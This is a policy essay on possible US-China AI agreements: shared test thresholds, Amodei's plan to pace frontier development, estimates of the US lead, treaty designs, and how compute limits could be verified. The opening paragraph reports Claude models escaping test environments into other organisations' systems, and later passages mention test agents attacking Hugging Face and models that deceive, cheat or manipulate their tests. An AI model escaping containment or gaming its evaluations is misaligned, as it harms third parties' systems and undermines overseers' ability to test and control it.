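Both countries have reason to want better ways to contain models during tests. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September about models that bypass test environments and attack real systems. Better containment would protect whoever runs the test and others whose systems the model could reach, and it would do little to help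 a rival build a stronger model.

### Who would set the pass mark?

Neither government has a body with clear authority to decide when a model is too dangerous. Asia Society calls this an expertise-authority gap. In Washington, CAISI knows the most about testing but cannot stop a release. The National Security Agency has far more influence and understands hacking, but as a spy agency it is an awkward choice for talks with China. The White House cyber office has sought the leading role, although its usual work is defending networks.

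In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about early February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That may settle who is in charge, but a coordinating body won't have the legal power to enforce a pass mark.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can hold back a public AI service, but it specialises in information control and data. The Chinese laboratories that can test models cannot set national limits. Asia Society found no sign that these laboratories could run classified tests with China's security services, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does with American ones.

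The gap matters much less for an exchange of methods. If their governments let them meet, engineers from CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could compare how they count successful attacks without needing the authority to ban anything. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the United States, told the Brookings audience that standards and guidelines were more realistic than arms control at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data that arms control needs. Joint work on tests could supply some of that data.

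Asia Society hopes the talks will push each side to give its testers more authority. This could happen, because a government that has to name a counterpart must first decide who does its testing. But the White House's treatment of CAISI this year suggests that political leaders don't always want independent testers to gain authority.

A common pass mark would also have to be public, or at least known to both governments. The June order keeps secret the level at which Washington considers a model's hacking skills dangerous, so a Chinese developer cannot aim to stay below it. The two countries could agree on a separate joint threshold, such as the 5 percent in the example, and keep their national ones classified. Each would learn a little about what the other will tolerate, but any shared limit would probably require at least that much disclosure.

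## A shared limit on the pace of frontier development

A common pass mark would hold back a finished model that failed its tests, but the developer could keep training the next one. *Pacing* goes further by deliberately slowing frontier development so that safeguards can keep up. Neither government has proposed it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the best-known plan on 12 September 2026, twelve days before Trump received Xi at the White House.

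### Amodei's argument

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process usually called *recursive self-improvement*. He worries that, left unchecked, this process could outpace developers' ability to understand and control what they build.

He is also alarmed by the July attack on Hugging Face. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents with the same faults but more skill could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

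Either fear would justify a slowdown only if developers could use the extra time. Amodei thinks they had no use for it in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how an AI agent deceives or cheats. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can study this behavior directly. He believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

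Amodei's last premise is that if democracies slow down by more than the American lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also asked the government to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) also lists protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

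The plan itself has three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check the training process as well as finished models, and they report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
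- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. On 30 November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines an American law. The sequel's proposals include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He still wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

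The premise that China must not get ahead appeared earlier at Anthropic, which argued in May that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage in compute keeps them in front. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in models does not obviously lead to military domination, and factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. This matters for a treaty because the second step could make the third harder.

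### How large is the lead?

We can apply Amodei's cap on the slowdown only if we know how far behind China is. In June, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at "only six to nine months" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Trump told CBS in November that the lead was a year. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months covers only open-weight models and cyber tasks. Epoch AI, whose index appeared in the worked example above, finds an average lag of about seven months.

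Epoch dates each model by its public release. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months first, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so the real gap is probably larger than seven months. A December analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds about two months to account for this, a figure its author presents as a personal estimate.

These figures are a problem for Amodei. Suppose the United States would reach some dangerous level of capability in 24 months and China in 31. If only the United States slows down, it can delay by up to seven months and still reach that level no later than China. The limit is the same whether it slows slightly for a long time or stops completely for a shorter one. Even Trump's estimate of the lead would allow only the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

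Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the shortfall is far worse. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

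The disagreement is mostly about how long it takes to make a very capable AI system safe, which nobody can estimate well. A pause would also send China an uncertain signal. It would cost American companies money, which makes it more believable than a speech, but the Chinese observers who think Washington seeks guardrails only when its lead is shrinking could take it as confirmation.

### The refusals

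Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, answered Amodei and Altman within days. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," he wrote, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, so they can slow it down without a new law. If they refused to slow down without the regulation they preferred, he would conclude that they were trying to protect their market position. He added that they had a commercial reason to build more predictable models, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could cost them a great deal in court.

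He also predicted that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement", but he cited no Chinese refusal. In May, before the Beijing summit, he had been slightly more hopeful. He thought the two countries had some common interests but that agreement would be "a little bit limited", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

His advice to go ahead is hard to square with his warning in June that "every month counts". He was then arguing against an approval system for AI, and he may object to the government ordering a delay more than to the delay itself, though a delay would have the same effect on the American lead whether or not the government ordered it.

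Trump disagreed. He said on 14 September that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, and he repeated that he wanted to stay ahead of China.

The Chinese replies attacked the terms of the plan. On the same day, the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Global Times' *Targeting China’s AI* described the plan as choking off China first, widening the gap and then offering conditional talks about slowing down. That summary is unfriendly but gets the order roughly right, although Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in sequence.

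*China Daily* also suspected a commercial motive, calling the endorsements by Altman and Musk part of a "coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors interested. It compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Yet it wrote that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and mentioned the coming dialogue as an opportunity, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

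These statements reject a slowdown that comes with tighter controls on China, but none rejects one that applies to both countries on terms they negotiated together. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing the day after the ministry's reply that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. He no longer speaks for the government and called only for dialogue, so his remark doesn't show that Beijing would accept a limit.

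### ChinaTalk's case for slowing down alone

If China did not join, the United States could still consider slowing down on its own. ChinaTalk's December analysis argues that the common fear that Chinese developers would then keep their pace and take the lead is too pessimistic, because much of China's speed comes from following the United States.

The author calls this *drafting*, after the cyclist who rides close behind another and saves effort. It includes distillation, but a developer can also copy methods that American companies have already proved, or wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks far more cheaply. Theft and published research help as well. To estimate what all this is worth, the author combines Epoch's measured gap with work by the think tank IFP:

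1. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Given how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. IFP estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 months, half of the lead. It relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its own R1 model.
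4. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch observes.

ChinaTalk concludes that China is about 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely.

The agreement between IFP and Epoch is encouraging, but the author's own corrections weaken it. If American companies hide another two months of progress, the real lead is nine months. Compute should produce a lead of 13 months, so drafting would account for only the four-month difference, yet the author suspects it is worth more than 6.5 months. Both corrections can be right only if the compute advantage is worth more than IFP estimates, perhaps 16 months.

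Chinese developers might also owe some of their speed to better software rather than to following American developers. ChinaTalk doubts this because companies with more compute can run more experiments, American innovations outnumber Chinese ones, and Chinese innovations spread to the United States too. These points seem right, but they don't show that Chinese software contributes nothing. Whatever part of the 6.5 months comes from Chinese engineering would remain if American development slowed.

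### Restricting compute or automated research

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the United States limits what its companies put into development, perhaps by capping their compute or restricting how far they use AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose a good part of its lead but stay ahead.

IFP's numbers allow a rough check. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would still have eight times as much as the Chinese, and the lead from compute alone would fall from 13 months to just under 10. If they gave up three-quarters, it would fall to 6.5. If drafting still recovered half of that lead, the actual lead would be about five months in the first case and three in the second, which supports ChinaTalk's argument. But if drafting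 recovers a fixed 6.5 months rather than half, giving up three-quarters of the compute would eliminate the lead.

By the same arithmetic, a cut in compute delays development only briefly. Halving compute would set American developers back once, by about three months, and they would then advance at the old rate as their supply of chips grew again. A full year's delay would require them to give up more than nine-tenths of their compute, which would leave them barely ahead of China in chips. A fixed cap on their compute would slow them for longer, but they would eventually lose their lead as Chinese compute grew.

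Restricting automated research is riskier to do alone. If recursive self-improvement is as strong as Amodei fears, a Chinese developer that used it freely could gain much faster than expected from its chips. ChinaTalk identifies coding by AI agents as the field where China appears to have drafted most and is closest to the United States. A developer needs the same skill to automate AI research, which is mostly software work.

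### Delaying release

In the second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but wait longer to release each new model to the public. Musk seems to expect something like this, since he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from release, Outlook India reported. ChinaTalk predicts that delays would preserve the true gap between American and Chinese capabilities, and perhaps widen it, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from.

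Suppose, based on ChinaTalk's estimates, that a Chinese developer needs 7 months to match an American model it can study, or 13.5 months if it works alone. Assume also that it learns nothing useful until the American model comes out.

| American company holds the finished model for | Chinese developer matches it after | Chinese model comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 months | 7 months after the American one |
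| 6 months | 13 months | 7 months after |
| 12 months | 13.5 months | 1.5 months after |
| 18 months | 13.5 months | 4.5 months before |

In this table, a six-month delay leaves the public gap unchanged and nearly doubles the true gap. If the delay is longer, the Chinese developer does better by working alone, and if it is long enough, the Chinese developer releases first. The example is too favorable to the Americans, because no developer would sit idle for six months and secrets can leak or be stolen before a release. The actual loss from a six-month delay is therefore between zero and six months of the public lead. In the earlier example of a three-month safety review, which left out drafting, the leader lost the full three months.

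Better defences against distillation would also change the result. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic, early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind even without a release delay, and a delay will have less effect because Chinese developers will already be gaining less from US models.

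The larger problem is that delaying release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. It gives banks and hospitals time to repair their software, but it does little about the two things that alarmed Amodei: automated AI research, which happens inside companies, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were in an internal test. A country that only delayed releases would also store its most dangerous models for longer, which makes them a more valuable target for thieves.

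The evidence supports a modest version of ChinaTalk's conclusion. The United States could probably require a few months of testing before release without an agreement and without losing its lead. It could also accept a small cut in compute. ChinaTalk's figures don't support a unilateral slowdown of a year or two in the development of new capabilities. Chinese developers' reliance on American models wouldn't preserve the US lead during such a slowdown, because they could keep learning from released models until they caught up.

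### How large a lead would be enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that better estimates will settle the matter. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would extend the United States' lead and so make it more comfortable with limiting the pace of development. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies seemed to imply that a larger lead was always better.

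She thinks the reason is psychological. When benchmarks show China behind, people turn to some other Chinese advantage, and she finds that many of these matter little for frontier models:

- *Talent.* Famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- *Electricity.* China generates about twice as much as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's consumption, and spare power cannot replace missing chips.
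- *Data.* Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, so developers in both countries start from much the same material.

As long as the fear remains, Qian argues, "get ahead first" will work as a permanent argument against regulating the pace.

Qian explains well why the demand for a bigger lead never comes with a number. Some of the fear is reasonable, because published estimates of the lead run from six months to a year, and a government that slows down by nine months on the strength of a nine-month estimate has no room for error. But a government can set a rule that allows for this uncertainty. If Washington wanted to slow down by six months and thought its estimate might be three months too high, it would need a measured lead of nine months. By ChinaTalk's count, which includes hidden models, it already has one. No American official has said that the country would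 slow down at a lead of nine months or any other figure, which Qian's explanation would predict.

Under the plan, the United States would slow down once it is safely ahead, but the plan doesn't specify how large that lead must be. This is also a problem for diplomacy, because it gives Chinese officials little reason to distinguish the plan from containment.

### Salib's proposal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the American law professor Peter Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein argue that Washington should seek a mutual pacing deal rather than wait for a bigger lead. They claim that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They also argue that Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

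The claim about second place fits what the Fudan scholar wrote about entrenching existing disparities. The historical evidence is less clear, since Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 when it expected to fall further behind without a limit. The threat could likewise make Beijing expect American controls to push it further behind. The word "permanently" also matters, since a limit that expires after two years wouldn't fix either country's rank for good.

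A mutual deal could not keep China in second place for ever, so the United States would have to accept that China may one day catch up. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and a president who believes that will not offer China parity. Washington would therefore have to change its mind before Salib's plan could put any pressure on Beijing.

Washington's threat could be to throttle trade in general, with tariffs or bans, or to throttle Chinese AI in particular, by cutting off chips and rented compute. The article's subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", allows both readings because "trade" can be a noun or a verb. If it is a verb, the United States would give up the throttling in exchange for pacing.

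The United States tried general trade pressure in 2025. It raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent that April, and China answered with tariffs of 125 percent and licence requirements for seven rare earth metals. Within weeks carmakers were short of rare earth magnets, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for several days. Both governments lowered their tariffs in May. In October China announced much wider rare earth controls, Trump threatened another 100 percent tariff, and both sides backed down again. China could restrict rare earths again if the United States made a trade threat over AI. The United States is trying to develop other suppliers, but new mines and refineries take years to build, and the argument over pacing concerns the next year or two. A general trade threat would probably end in another trade truce, with no agreement about AI.

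Cutting off compute is more promising because the United States has far more of it. IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so an effective ban on renting would raise it. The threat is also credible because Washington has carried out similar ones. China could still retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, or by working harder to build its own chips, which would weaken the next threat.

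For a threat to work, the side making it must also be willing to withdraw it if the other side complies. In November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips without asking for a slowdown. The rules could still become leverage, but only if Washington were willing to lift them. Amodei wants the controls to stay while the two countries coordinate, and Singer opposes any exchange of chips for safety promises. Controls that will stay regardless of what Beijing signs give it no reason to sign an agreement. Even if Washington offered to lift them, Beijing would have to trust a later president not to bring them back.

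Easing chip restrictions in return for a slowdown would also be risky, because China could break the agreement and then race with better equipment than before. The United States could reduce this risk by relaxing its rules in stages, allowing a few months of rented compute at a time and stopping if China broke its word. Renting suits this approach better than exporting because a data centre owner can cut off a customer's access, while chips already shipped cannot be recalled.

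### Three designs for a treaty

A pacing treaty could impose a common ceiling, a simultaneous halt or an equal slowdown. In the earlier example, the ceiling let the follower catch up, the halt froze the gap, and the slowdown kept the capability gap the same but increased the time by which the follower lagged. Each design requires the two governments to believe different things.

| Design | Washington would have to believe | Beijing would have to believe |
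|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling | Being ahead above the ceiling is more dangerous than useful | The Americans have no stronger model hidden |
| Simultaneous halt | It can use the time well and restart quickly if China cheats | The halt will end on terms it helped to set |
| Equal slowdown | It can measure the Chinese pace | It would not catch up much sooner without a deal |

A ceiling comes closest to what Salib thinks China could sign. The United States would also give up less under a ceiling than a comparison of models suggests. If both countries had equally capable models and American companies still had 16 times the compute, those companies could run roughly 16 times as many copies, serve more customers and put more AI agents to work. Trump could present that as staying ahead. Because of that compute advantage, Beijing would probably ask for more chips before accepting a ceiling.

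The ceiling can rise over time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AI systems above a specified capability level are developed, which amounts to raising a ceiling on set dates. Suppose the leader is at 167 points and the follower at 159.5, each gaining 15 points a year, and the treaty allows 170 in the first year and 180 in the second. Both countries reach 170 within the first year, wait until it ends, and reach 180 together after about 20 months. Without a treaty, the leader would have reached 180 in a little over 10 months. The treaty therefore delays the first arrival at 180 by nearly ten months, whereas the leader could have delayed it by only six by slowing down alone. Later steps would add to the delay.

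A halt is simpler to describe, and Lifland's opening pause is a version of it. But companies would keep buying chips and collecting ideas during the halt, and could use them all at once when it ended. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists such "overhangs" among the risks of restraint, since society would have had no time to adapt to the sudden progress. The country with more chips would advance further, so a Chinese government would want the treaty either to cover chip purchases or to lift the halt gradually, which would turn it into a rising ceiling.

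The equal slowdown is the closest to Amodei's own idea of pacing, but also the hardest to define, because negotiators would have to choose whether to measure inputs such as compute or results on tests. China might give up less by agreeing than it appears. If part of its speed comes from building on American work, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers somewhat whether or not Beijing signed. Beijing would mainly give up the chance to use those months to catch up, and its leaders would do that only if they feared the technology, or American controls, more than they wanted to be first.

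Xi's repeated calls for human control are a sign that he takes the danger seriously, but they don't show how much progress he would give up to reduce it. In a September Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible and that the two presidents only needed to create political space by acknowledging the risks to both countries. They have since done roughly that. Agreeing on a rising ceiling for models would require a trade in which Trump accepts parity in models and Xi accepts that the United States keeps more chips.

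## Whether either side could check the other

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, thinks the United States could not tell whether China was keeping an agreement on AI. In September 2026 he contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He said that signing an agreement anyway would "hand the whole ball game to China".

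Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, made nearly the opposite case that week. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that the distrust will last and wants the two countries to agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development work slows or pauses when one appears. The signs include AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their tests, sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber skills, and unusual jumps in compute use. She calls perfect verification impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable and have consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice.

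Sacks's objection still applies to most of this plan. A foreign government might notice a jump in compute, but the other signs appear inside a company, and the US government would learn of them in a Chinese laboratory only if someone there told it. A company that knows a warning sign will halt its work also has a reason not to look for one. Thorbecke's more modest goal, that each side can see what the other is doing about the risks, would be enough for an exchange of information, but probably not for a limit that makes either country give up its lead.

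The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries and finds that it can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In terms of this model, Sacks and Wagman disagree about what monitoring can find and how much it would cost.

### A secret run on 160,000 chips

Suppose the two countries ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in both China's draft export rules and California's law. One of them secretly plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶, 25 times as large as the largest run behind any Chinese model released as of October. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it would need 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

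If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training at 40 percent of its peak speed, the run needs about 160,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, they draw about 225 megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, the chips alone cost $4.8 billion.

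### Counting chips and tracing their sale

A rival could first notice a training run when the other country buys the chips for it. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore argues that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

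Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The secret run needs less than a sixth of that, so a chip count cannot rule it out today.

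In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls, and suggest that the same methods could be used to monitor an international agreement. They rate checks of shipping documents as low in effectiveness, because smugglers can forge papers, and two newer ideas as high. In one of these, the authorities ask an owner at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip, which the owner cannot do if it has sold the chip on.

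A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take four milliseconds to travel there and back, the chip can be at most about 400 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The method doesn't work while a chip is in a box or a warehouse. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine near the server could then reply in its place.

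American sales records also leave out chips that China makes for itself. To count those, Washington would need access to Chinese factories.

### Satellites and electricity

A data centre that draws 225 megawatts is easy to spot from above. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because a site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on an otherwise small building. They rely on a single study, in which a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

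A satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and nearly all of them have ordinary commercial uses. Electricity records help a little, because a data centre draws much the same power day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. Each country would also have to get those records from the other's power companies, and in China the state owns the main ones.

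A government could try to hide the site underground or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. A single site of 160,000 chips would be even harder to hide.

### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and install cameras to make sure nothing is removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this could start immediately if governments allowed it. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as highly effective but would reserve them for the riskiest exports because the visits take so much labour.

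Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a facility with non-working dummies of the missing servers, bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one man posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on as well as count them. A random sample would be enough. If one server in twenty were a dummy, testing 60 would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

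The two countries would also need a way to inspect undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse. Scher (2026) cites this as a precedent in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* but notes that no country has ever used the right. Such a demand is a public accusation, and Washington and Beijing might be just as reluctant to make one.

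Inspectors could also restrict what a site can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer customers' questions, since sending text takes little bandwidth, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would have to watch the cables but would not need to see any code.

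### Finding out what the chips did

A training run may be easiest to hide in a data centre that everyone knows about. A company with 160,000 declared chips could claim to be serving customers while training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues describe several technical ways to detect this.

Each chip could keep a signed log of the work it has done. This would give the most detailed evidence, but the chip's owner would have a strong incentive to tamper with it, and security features on chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security features, despite its high security rating. If existing chips proved too insecure, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

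Separate devices can record a sample of the data that passes between chips. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, though the most thorough would require redesigned equipment. Scher and Thiergart think they could design and test one kind of secure add-on device in less than two years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to record everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, without needing a processor that both governments trust. Someone still has to work out from the recording whether the company obeyed the rule.

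Sensors record how much electricity the AI chips use, and analysts compare it with the amount the declared work should have needed. The comparison is imprecise. To keep the errors small, a government might need a sensor for almost every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

Inspectors could check a company's account of how it trained a model by repeating part of the training. The company would declare its code and data and hand over copies of the model saved during training. The inspectors would choose one copy at random, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result roughly matched the next copy. Repeating one percent of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 1,600 chips for 90 days. Researchers have found ways to fake such records, so inspectors would need further tests.

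Re-running shows that a company did the work it declared, but it doesn't detect undeclared work. Power sensors could help detect that work by showing whether the chips had time for it. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in a combination of such methods, although they expect cheats to get around the technical ones until engineers have done much more research.

### Staff and spies

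Many people know about a large training run. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the builders and technicians. Governments could let inspectors interview these people and could reward those who report violations. The US financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher adds that offers of asylum could cover a whistleblower's family.

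These methods need no new hardware, so the two countries could use them soon, but they depend on how many people know about a secret project and how afraid those people are to talk. A Chinese engineer who exposed a state project to American inspectors might face an espionage charge, and so might an American with a security clearance who exposed a US project to Chinese inspectors. Interviewers cannot reliably tell who is lying, and scientists have not shown that polygraphs can. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, so fewer people may know about a secret project in future.

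Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, follow payments and recruit informants without the other country's consent, and they already do so regardless of what the two presidents sign. But their findings are hard to use in a dispute, because a government that publishes its evidence may reveal how it got it. If it withholds the evidence, the other side can deny everything, and third countries won't know whom to believe.

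### Smaller and scattered work

The secret run is easy to notice mainly because it is large, fast and in one place. The figures below for other kinds of work use the same assumptions about speed and power.

| Work | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| The full run in 90 days at one site | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| The full run in two years at one site | 20,000 | 28 MW |
| The full run in 90 days across 32 sites | 5,000 | 7 MW |
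| Post-training with 1 percent of the operations, in 90 days | 1,600 | 2.2 MW |
| An experiment of 10²¹ operations, in under four days | 8 | 11 kW |

Splitting the training run across 32 sites puts each one below the limit for satellite detection. The country still has to obtain 160,000 chips and link the sites with fast connections. Communication between sites would slow the work, and the connections would leave traces too. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips rather than search for secret data centres.

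*Post-training* is further training that improves a finished model, for instance at programming or working through long problems. If it takes one percent of the operations of the full run, 1,600 chips are enough, and they would cost about $48 million. A country could start from its own model or one whose weights anyone can download. Satellites would probably not reveal the work, nor would a chip count that left a million chips unaccounted for.

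Research into better training methods needs even less computing power. Scher cites a study that found researchers had used fewer than eight H100 chips, or the equivalent, to develop about half the methods behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. He calls that amount "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually have to test its results on more chips.

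Better methods also reduce the number of chips a large run needs. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, our run of 160,000 chips would shrink to 10,000 in four years and reach the satellite limit. Negotiators could lower the threshold, but each side would then have to watch far more buildings. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are larger than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 chips.

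### Would inspection be equal?

Beijing also has doubts about verification. Shortly before the September summit, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies", according to the Associated Press. Equal inspection would mean letting Chinese officials into American data centres.

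The United States would have more buildings to open to inspectors. It has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). But applying the same percentage margin of error to both countries would favour the United States. If China declared one million chips and the United States five million, and sensors could account for 95 percent of the work in each country, the missing 5 percent would be 50,000 chips in China and 250,000 in the United States. The Chinese chips would need more than nine months to complete the forbidden run, and the American ones less than two months. A fairer rule would allow each side the same number of unexplained chips, which would require American sensors to be five times as precise.

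The United States and China would also risk different secrets. A thief posing as an inspector could gain a lot by stealing American developers' private weights. China has fewer private weights to lose, but an honest declaration would show Washington how many chips China makes, how good they are and how well the export controls work. According to earlier research cited by Gan, arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure.

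Baker and colleagues think that countries could share the locations of their data centres, just as the Americans and the Soviets told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. To check models and code without exposing them, they propose a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspecting country supplies and secures the machines, while the inspected country controls the building and everything that leaves it. The inspectors' program could examine a secret model there and report only whether it complied. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic in a pilot project, using security features built into chips.

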